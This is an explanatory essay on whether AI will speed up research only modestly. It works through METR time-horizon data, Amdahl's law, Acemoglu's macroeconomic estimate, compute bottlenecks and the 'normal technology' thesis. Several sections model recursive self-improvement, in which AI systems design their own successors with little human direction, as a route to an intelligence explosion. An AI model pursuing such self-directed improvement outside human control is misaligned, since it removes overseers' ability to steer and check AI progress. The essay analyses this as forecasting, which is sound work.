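# Can modest AI productivity gains speed up research without disruptive change?

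## What the modest-gains view claims and what would count against it

The modest-gains view is that artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up research by a limited amount, under human direction, without disruptive change. A chemist or programmer would finish the week's work sooner, and a laboratory would produce somewhat more. Companies would spend years working out how to use the tools profitably, and everyone else would adjust much as people did to earlier office technology.

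People can be impressed by AI and still hold the modest-gains view. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about the AI researcher Demis Hassabis, said in a July 2026 interview in fasterplease's *FP! Week In Review #41* that the frontier is accelerating very fast but that the rollout will "take a while". Economists use the term "diffusion" for this spread of a technology into everyday use across organizations. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing in Normal Tech's *AGI is not a milestone* that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work, would have no immediate impact on the world.

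### Three claims

The view joins three claims, and each can be true or false without the others:

- Claim A: AI speeds up research.
- Claim B: the gain stays modest and human-directed. Human-directed means that people choose the questions, design the work and judge the results, while AI carries out parts of it.
- Claim C: the economy, jobs and institutions absorb the gain without disruptive change, which is change too fast or too large for institutions to adjust to.

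Claim A is the easiest to test. Experimenters can give some researchers AI, withhold it from others, and compare how long the two groups take. If the researchers with AI take just as long, or longer, that would count against the claim for that kind of work. It would also count against the claim if a whole field used AI every day for years without producing more results.

Claim B needs a numerical threshold for "modest", and nobody has agreed on one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, watches for AI to cause a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own AI progress, according to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models). A doubling seems a reasonable threshold, since two years of progress in one is not a modest gain. The "human-directed" half of the claim would fail, even if gains were modest, if AI picked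 the question, ran the work and decided whether the answer was right. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human work.

A break in a long-running statistical series would be evidence against claim C. For example, output growth might leave its decades-long range, employment in exposed occupations might fall faster than people find other work, or students might stop pursuing a particular career. A new capability that arrives before anyone has prepared for it would also count against the claim, such as a way to find software vulnerabilities faster than maintainers can fix them. High test scores are not evidence against claim C, and claim B gets no support from calm economic statistics.

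The evidence as of October 2026 counted against claim B but was consistent with claim C. That month, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments). AI's abilities and the revenue of AI companies had exceeded nearly all of the forecasts. But Todd and most of the forecasters had expected no large effect on output or employment by then, and there was none.

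One half of claim B can hold while the other fails. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to the summary in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remained in control, and most of the speed-up came from their use of AI as an assistant. The research was therefore still human-directed, but the gains were no longer modest, or only barely so. The reverse is also easy to imagine, with AI helping researchers only a little but still replacing call center workers.

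### Four levels of measurement

Much of the disagreement about AI and research comes from applying a number measured at one level to a different level. The four levels are benchmark scores, a worker's output, a field's rate of progress, and the economy.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks used to compare AI models. A single benchmark becomes less useful once models score near the top, so researchers have built longer-lasting measures from many tasks. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and estimated that the best models at the time had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

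The name "time horizon" misleads people. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours; when the AI succeeds at them, it usually finishes several times faster. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can take over an eight-hour working day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the reasons: the tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, they have clear criteria for success, and the human times are those of a capable person new to the project. For tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. METR's current tasks also give unreliable results above 16 hours.

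A capability index combines many benchmarks into a single score. The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks and gives models more credit for doing well on the harder ones. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI scaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and found at its launch that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason step by step appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. At 5 points per doubling, that is nearly three doublings of the time horizon a year instead of little more than one.

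Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which uses the same method and adds the company's internal benchmarks, as abstatisticalconsulting explained in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. The public version of METR's report on Anthropic centers on the slope of this index. METR found other internal evidence more informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outside readers therefore have to rely mainly on the index, and equal steps on an index need not be equal steps in ability. *General capability* compares this to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in cleverness as going from 85 to 100.

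At the level of a worker's output the usual measure is labor uplift: how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it. Even here the answer depends on what counts as work. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found a median reported gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of what people produced. One likely cause is that AI tempts people into jobs they would never have bothered with, such as an interactive dashboard for data that a plain table would have served. (These are people's own estimates, and METR suspects that some of them are too high.)

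The pace of progress is how fast a whole field or company advances compared with an earlier period. It differs from staff productivity because of bottlenecks, which are steps that AI does not speed up and that therefore limit the speed of the whole. The economy is affected last, and diffusion adds further delays there.

A hypothetical battery laboratory shows how a large gain on an AI benchmark can lead to much smaller gains in research speed and economic growth. A new AI model scores three times as high as its predecessor on a data-analysis benchmark. One of the laboratory's chemists used to spend two days of a five-day week on data analysis and now spends half a day. Five days' work takes three and a half, so the labor uplift is about 1.4. A project used to last twelve months, with six months of staff work and six months of charging and discharging test cells on a rig. At that rate, the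 staff work shrinks to 4.2 months, but the rig time stays the same, so the project lasts 10.2 months and the laboratory's pace rises by 18%. If better batteries had been adding 0.1 percentage points a year to economic growth, and every battery laboratory in the world made the same gain, that contribution would rise to about 0.12 points, an increase too small to notice in the national accounts.

Kwa worked through a real case of this kind, Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa estimated that each researcher got about 2.8 times as much research done, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helped them with nothing else. But AI research also needs computing power, which does not increase when researchers work faster. Allowing for that, Kwa estimated that the research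 itself sped up by a factor of about 1.8. Others at METR dispute the assumptions. AI may also write wordier code than people do, which would lower both estimates, but the gap between eight and 1.8 is still too wide to ignore.

METR's November investigation found a wider gap between self-reported productivity and the pace of progress. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that progress over the past year was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bottlenecks probably explain some of the difference, and staff overestimating their own productivity probably explains some of the rest.

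### Gradual and slow are different things

In AI research the dwindling can reverse, because the field produces better AI, which the people or machines doing the research can then use. The statistician I. J. Good described where this might lead in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

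I. J. Good's argument gives a reason to think that each machine could design a better one, but not that the next improvement will come as quickly as the last. If improvements become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them, progress fades out. The feedback condition is the condition under which AI that improves AI makes progress accelerate instead. Whether AI research meets it is an open question that Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham took up in work METR presented in July 2026. If the condition holds, automated AI research could compress many years of progress into months, according to economic models cited in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, which SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good* lists among failed predictions. The missed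 date counts against his ability to forecast dates, but not against his reasoning about self-improvement.

Progress can be both gradual and fast, so an argument against the sudden jump that the word "explosion" suggests does not show that change will be slow. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a jump by how many years of past progress would have produced the same improvement. By that measure, progress is gradual when no single step equals many years of past progress, even if the steps in one year add up to a large change.

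In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff. Takeoff is the transition from AI having a small influence on the world to AI having an overwhelming one. He called it slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, closer to the usual rate, doubling takes more than 23 years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow" only for takeoffs that last decades or centuries.

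Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, checked Christiano's definition against estimates of world output since prehistory. The only apparent exceptions to "slow" growth were a doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC and, on very thin data, a faster-than-slow doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of farming. The Industrial Revolution therefore counts as slow, even though it disrupted the institutions of the time, so a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would not support claim C.

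Gradual progress can even fail Christiano's test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI may have no great effect on the economy until just before it makes up most of it. In an invented example, AI starts at a thousandth of world output and grows fivefold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total growth in successive years is then about 3%, 5%, 12%, 44% and 145%. Output more than doubles in the fifth year without having doubled over the previous four. Yet AI grows at the same rate throughout, and total growth looks almost normal for the first two years.

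Christiano's expectations have since changed. In November 2026 lectures, which 80,000 Hours published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano said that much faster gains in AI capabilities were likely within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research.

### The state of AI in December 2026

The AI discussed here is mostly large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can write prose, computer code and mathematical proofs. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which use tools and work on a task over many steps. Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini) make the leading models, and Anthropic at least has used stronger ones internally before releasing them. Mathematics has changed most visibly. Todd reported that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes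 a weekly survey of the field, covered the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in *AI #194* and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpoge in *AI #196*. By early December, when GPT-6.2 Astra was the newest frontier model, *AI #197* reported that the US government and several large technology companies were urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in code-breaking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it.

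## How gains on single tasks add up to faster research

In the battery laboratory described above, AI made data analysis four times as fast, yet the laboratory's pace rose by only 18%. A short formula gives that result. Suppose AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the new length of a job that used to take one unit of time. The part that AI doesn't speed up still takes 1 − p, and the other part shrinks from p to p/s. In the laboratory, data analysis took up a fifth of the project and became four times as fast, so p is 0.2 and s is 4. The project now takes 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85 of its old length, and S is 1.18.

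### Amdahl's law

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would help less than people hoped because some parts of a program have to run one after another.

Two people who accept the law can still make very different forecasts. A skeptic thinks AI will help with 30% of research and double the speed of that part. That gives 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85, so S is about 1.18, the same as in the battery laboratory. An enthusiast thinks AI will help with 60% of research and make that part ten times as fast. That gives 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46, so S is about 2.17. If "modest" means at most doubling the pace of research, the skeptic's forecast is well within that limit and the enthusiast's is slightly above it.

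S can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. The ceiling is 1.43 when p is 0.3, 2.5 when p is 0.6, and 10 when p is 0.9. Widening the range of tasks AI helps with therefore tends to matter more than speeding up the tasks it already does. S would rise to exactly the same figure, 1.43, whether the skeptic's AI became infinitely fast or stayed at double speed but helped with 60% of the work.

The law assumes a constant p, but p has been rising. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) used the lengths of the 96 tasks on which METR measures time horizons to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the remaining human-only work. Starting from p = 0.6, two more doublings would leave people with 6.4% of the work and raise the ceiling on the speedup from 2.5 to nearly 16. However, METR's tasks are mostly software, and a longer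 time horizon doesn't make a test cell charge faster, so p must rise much more slowly in a battery laboratory.

Amdahl's law also describes a team that goes on working in the same way. A real team would rearrange its work around whatever became cheap. If simulations cost almost nothing, the battery chemists could run thousands of them and build only the three most promising cells, which would take some of the load off the test rig. Tadepalli allows for this kind of substitution between tasks. At the paper's central setting the ceiling for p = 0.6 is about 10 instead of 2.5. (That setting comes from a model of AI and economic growth. Nobody has measured it in a laboratory.)

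### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, applied similar accounting to the whole economy. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. The theorem says that a cost saving on one task raises total productivity by the size of the saving times the task's share of the economy. A company that spends 5% of its budget on invoicing and makes invoicing 14% cheaper saves 0.7% overall. For AI the steps are these:

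1. Tasks that AI could take over or help with make up about 20% of US work, weighted by wages.
2. Within ten years, employers will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks. That leaves 0.2 × 0.23, or about 4.6% of the economy.
3. Where employers do use AI, it saves 27% of labor costs on average. Labor accounts for a little over half of the total cost, so the total cost falls by about 14.4%.
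4. The gain in productivity is 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66%.

The working-paper version of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. It predicts a somewhat larger gain in GDP, 1.1 to 1.6% over the same period, because higher productivity also attracts investment. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, US productivity has grown by an average of about 2% a year since 1947, which compounds to about 22% over a decade.

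Acemoglu then lowered the productivity estimate further, because the 27% saving comes from early experiments on easy-to-learn tasks such as routine writing. In harder tasks, much depends on context, and there is often no objective measure of success for an AI to learn from. Allowing for this reduced the estimate in an April 2024 draft from 0.71% to under 0.55%, according to the excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

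The multiplication is sound for small changes, so critics have questioned the inputs. The first three steps all describe AI as it was around 2023. The 20% reflects what people then thought language models could do, and the 23% comes from research on computer vision, a different technology. If AI could instead help with half of all work, employers found it profitable for half of that, and it saved 30% of the total cost, the gain would be 0.25 × 0.3 = 7.5% over ten years, or about 0.7% a year. Tyler Cowen, the economist who wrote the Marginal Revolution post, thought a gain of 0.71 percentage points every year was plausible, whereas Acemoglu's draft had 0.71% for the whole decade. Even this tenfold increase would only raise productivity growth from 2% to 2.7% a year, which people would notice over time but which is hard to call disruptive.

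Company managers expect gains between these estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is twice Acemoglu's total in less than a third of the time.

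A more serious objection is that the calculation leaves out new kinds of work, because Hulten's theorem counts only savings on work people already do. Acemoglu told MIT, "I don't think we know those yet", when discussing new kinds of work. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a forecast, but it isn't evidence that there will be few of them. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out that many other academic economists predict far larger effects.

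The most important omission from Acemoglu's estimate is faster science. A cost saving raises productivity once, while faster research raises it again every year. Suppose research is the source of the usual 2% growth, and AI speeds up all research by the battery laboratory's 18%. Growth would rise to about 2.36% a year, and after ten years productivity would be about 3.6% higher than otherwise. That is more than five times Acemoglu's total, from a gain in research speed that most people would call modest. Acemoglu left out faster science because large effects seemed unlikely within ten years. This is a reasonable objection to some extent, since a new battery material can take a decade to reach a factory, but it weakens over longer periods.

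### The feedback condition

So far AI has been a tool that arrives from outside. In AI research it is also the product, and economists who study the resulting loop use an equation for how fast software improves:

g = k·R^λ·A^(−β)

A is the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work a model does with a given amount of computing power. R is the amount of research, k is a constant, and g is the yearly growth rate of A. Doubling R multiplies g by 2^λ, where λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. Doubling A divides g by 2^β, where β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Economists have found such diminishing returns in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where steady progress has taken more and more researchers.

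With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays the same while A rises, so growth slows down. Now let AI do all of the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting R = c·A into the equation (c is another constant) gives

g = k·c^λ·A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller than β, AI still improves itself, but more and more slowly. If they are equal, growth continues at a steady rate. Researchers often write this feedback condition as r = λ/β, with acceleration when r is above 1.

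Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) worked through an example in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* using λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. These values give an exponent of 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast after nine doublings, or about 17 months. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks.

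Small changes in the exponents lead to a very different outcome. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before. The first still takes 4.5 months, but the ninth takes about two years. The ratio r alone doesn't determine the speed. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.4, about the same as in the example by Chan and colleagues. But the exponent is only 0.2, and a tenfold acceleration takes about two and a half years instead of 17 months.

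By the ninth doubling in the fast case, A doubles in about two weeks, but Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies could keep improving the same model without retraining it, but nobody knows how much they would gain that way. The equation doesn't account for time spent waiting on training, so its later steps are less reliable than its early ones.

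Estimates of r are close to 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for the three areas behind the worked example. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and found central values between about 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the areas the range of uncertainty extended well below 1. An earlier estimate for chess programs was 0.83.

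Tadepalli split the condition into two parts. AI has to become able to do a larger share of research tasks, and it has to need less computing power, so that the same machines can supply more AI researchers. Progress on either one alone fades out. The first part seems to hold comfortably, with a return of 3.45. The return for the second is 1.07, because the efficiency of AI models has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. Both parts held in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs across their plausible ranges. Tadepalli rightly warns against reading that as a 49% chance of an intelligence explosion, since the percentage depends on how wide each input's range is.

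All these estimates come from years in which companies also bought far more computing power every year. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better software probably depended on this added computing power, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most of the estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

The condition R = c·A also assumes that AI does all of the research, which it doesn't yet do. Cunningham and colleagues derived a version for partial automation, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By their rough calculation, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if each extra ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive. They checked this against the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave no help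 at the start of that period. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated in a company survey that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, whereas meeting the condition would have required a more than ninefold increase over the 16 points.

The comparison favors AI because it treats the staff's own estimate as the gain in research. But an average over 16 points can include a steep rise toward the end, and the same paper finds that the return per point has been increasing. The paper dates from September 2026, before METR reported on the acceleration at Anthropic.

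### Does computing power block the loop?

An AI researcher needs computing power to test a new idea. If AI increases the amount of thinking a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, most of the new ideas may have to wait to be tested.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can largely make up for a lack of experiments, because they can be designed better or run at a smaller scale. If σ is below 1, research speed has a ceiling, however much labor AI adds. The table shows the pace of research when AI multiplies labor, computing power stays fixed, and labor and computing power have equal weight.

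| σ | Labor × 3 | Labor × 10 | Labor × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.9 | about 6 |
| 0.83 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

The top row is the same as Amdahl's law with p = 0.5. The rows hardly differ when labor triples, but their values range from 2 to 32 when it grows a thousandfold. So measurements at companies where AI has multiplied labor by three or four can't show which row is right. This is probably one reason the dispute has lasted.

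Epoch AI argued for a bottleneck using an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and equipment is about 0.7. If AI research is similar, it can't go faster than about six times today's speed. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replied that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. The manufacturing data cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labor to equipment, far smaller than the many thousandfold changes a software explosion would involve. The data also show the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter and faster, as AI would. And more efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments.

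Davidson also argued that a ceiling of six is implausible in itself, given what unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers could do. That is mostly an appeal to intuition, and Davidson admits that a skeptic could accept the low ceiling. A stronger argument comes from history. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments at close to full scale. Software progress didn't slow down, though growth in staff and total computing power may have compensated for this. Davidson's best guess was a σ between 0.83 and 1, with a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year.

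Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using data from AI companies rather than factories. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, and the way the companies shifted their spending shows how readily computing power and researchers can replace each other. Their first model uses total computing power as the input and estimates σ at 2.58, which means thinking can easily replace computing. Their second model instead uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. It estimates σ at about zero, which means extra thinking doesn't speed up research unless the company can also run more experiments.

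The two results lead to opposite conclusions about the feedback condition. With σ above 1, λ only has to exceed β. With σ below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. The data are too limited to show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and, lacking better data, the paper assumes that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

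The case σ = 1 lies between the two: computing power slows the loop without setting a ceiling. An explosion then requires r times the weight of labor to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill guessed from companies' spending that computing power carries about two-thirds of the weight and labor one-third. Multiplying by one-third reduces even their highest estimate of r, 1.9, to about 0.6, so the explosion fades out. This reduction is too large if more efficient software also makes experiments need less computing power, as Davidson argued.

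Researchers still disagree about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most computing power to find and check, which supports the view that computing power is a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues counter that researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models and may learn to do it better. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers to see how much they discover with each. Only a large AI company could afford to do that at a realistic scale.

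### From labor uplift to pace of progress

The bottom row of the table, with σ = 1, is also the usual starting point for converting labor uplift into pace of progress. As a formula it is

pace = L^0.5·C^0.5

L is labor uplift and C is computing power, both equal to 1 without AI help. If AI adds no chips, C stays at 1 and the pace of progress is the square root of L. To make progress 1.7 times as fast, AI then has to multiply labor by 1.7², or about 2.9. Staff who become 1.7 times as productive make progress only 1.3 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's report on Anthropic to imply that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, and stressed that this is a much bigger change than a labor uplift of 1.7.

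The exponent of 0.5 is a convenient guess. Cunningham and colleagues show that if companies spend their money sensibly, the exponent on labor should equal labor's share of the research budget. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of one-third for that share, a pace of 1.7 needs a labor uplift of 4.9. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how their research spending divides between staff and equipment, which would replace the guess with a measured value.

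Experts disagree widely about how much a gain in staff productivity speeds up research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares three views of how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. The author's guess is about five times, a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project implies about eight, and Anthropic's published statement seems to imply about 40. In the formula, these correspond to exponents on labor of 0.43, 0.33 and 0.19. Kwa's estimate for Anthropic, in which a labor uplift of 2.8 sped up research 1.8 times, corresponds to 0.57. Making researchers four times as productive could therefore make progress anywhere from 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast, depending on the estimate.

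The labor uplift is no better known. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, collected estimates from the first half of 2026. The lowest was a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, from a METR study of programmers, and the highest was a factor of four, from Anthropic's staff survey. Under the square-root formula, the pace of research would barely change at the low end and would double at the high end.

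Software research drives only part of AI progress, because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software research and added computing power each account for about half of recent progress. On that assumption, if software research went three times as fast and computing power kept growing at its old rate, AI overall would progress twice as fast.

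### Values that make the modest-gains view true

A doubling of the pace is again the limit of "modest". Under Amdahl's law, a field that depends on physical experiments stays below that limit if AI can speed up less than half of its work, however large the speed-up. If the share p is above one half, the pace doubles once the speed-up s on that share reaches p/(p − 0.5). That is 6 for p = 0.6 but only 2.25 for p = 0.9, so a field where AI can help with nearly everything doubles its pace with quite ordinary tools.

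In AI research, gains stay modest while the labor uplift is below 4 if labor and computing power have equal weight, or below 8 if labor has a third of the weight. For gains to stay modest as AI improves, something must also stop the feedback loop. A β larger than λ could do this. So could a σ of 0.5 or less, which with equal weights keeps the pace from ever doubling. The weight of computing power could also be enough. If σ is 1 and r is 1.4, the loop fades once that weight exceeds about 0.29, and every published guess is well above that. The modest-gains view of AI research is therefore quite defensible in the long run, provided that the computing power needed for experiments doesn't fall as fast as software becomes more efficient. It is less secure in the short run, because a labor uplift of 4 is no longer a remote possibility.

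The economy-wide gain depends on the share of work affected multiplied by the average cost saving. Doubling productivity growth for a decade would require a product of about 22%, for example a 37% saving on 60% of all work. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% is about a thirtieth of that, so his conclusion could be roughly right even if his inputs were badly wrong, as long as the calculation excludes the effects of faster science. Particular occupations can also suffer large losses even when the total effect is small.

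These values can change separately. Cunningham and colleagues describe an acceleration limited to work that a computer can check quickly, such as software and mathematics, with little effect on messier jobs. Claim B would then fail in those fields, but economic growth would stay close to normal.

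## The argument that AI is a normal technology

The calculations above show how much a bottleneck can matter, but not why the bottlenecks should last. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest explanation in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Watters (2026) writes in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* that they meant it as a follow-up to their book *AI Snake Oil*. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to answer what they saw as misreadings.

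### What "normal" means

In the essay, "normal" describes how a technology reaches society, not how much it changes society, so electricity and the internet both count as normal. The essay contrasts this with the idea of AI as a separate species, acting on its own and perhaps superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in the guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they doubted it would convey this contrast.

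Those who call AI a normal technology expect a great deal of change. Narayanan (2026) compared AI to the Industrial Revolution in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan said that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely. People would keep the work that nobody has yet defined, including deciding what to do next.

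Many readers have complained that the label hides all this. Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still feels fairly abnormal. A review on the legal site Jotwell predicted that the phrase would cause "constructive misinterpretation". *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts several of the arguments about slow adoption but says the essay understates how far AI may change what it means to be human. The authors reply that they never meant "mundane", which clarifies their view, but the label is still a poor one because it needs so much explanation.

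The thesis therefore differs from the modest-gains view, although people often cite it in support of that view. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will stay in charge, which is half of claim B. But their argument doesn't require gains in AI research to be modest. They say it holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. On claim C, they predict slow change, which need not be smooth. They list large job losses in particular occupations and rising inequality among the likely harms, and mention the harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution.

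### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

The central premise is that a better AI model does not change the economy until it has passed through several further stages. The essay separates invention, innovation and diffusion, and treats adoption by individuals and firms as the start of diffusion. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan matched each stage with a way to measure it.

| Stage | What happens | Measure | What slows it |
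|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new AI methods, such as language models | Benchmarks | Computing costs; crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Uplift studies with professionals | Costly errors in real use; know-how nobody has written down |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Surveys | Learning and changing habits |
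| Diffusion | Organizations, laws and norms adjust | Economic statistics | Restructuring, regulation, collective decisions |

Self-driving cars show how the stages delay each other. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but developers could move them into harder traffic only after the cars had proved safe in easier traffic. That took more than two decades. An AI that has to learn a job by doing it can't learn faster than employers are willing to let it try.

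AI spreads most slowly in safety-critical uses. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 applications that predict people's behavior or outcomes to make decisions about them, such as assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe the failure of a more complex tool, which the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Cases like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

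In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that diffusion depends on how much people use a product and for what, not on whether it is available. They are answering the usual objection that AI is already spreading faster than any earlier technology, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access removes one old delay and has probably made diffusion slightly faster. The size of that speedup is a guess, and the figures they cite on hours of use come from 2024.

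### Why factories gained little from electricity at first

The main historical evidence is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David studied. Thomas Edison opened a central generating station in New York in 1882, but the productivity statistics showed little benefit for nearly 40 years.

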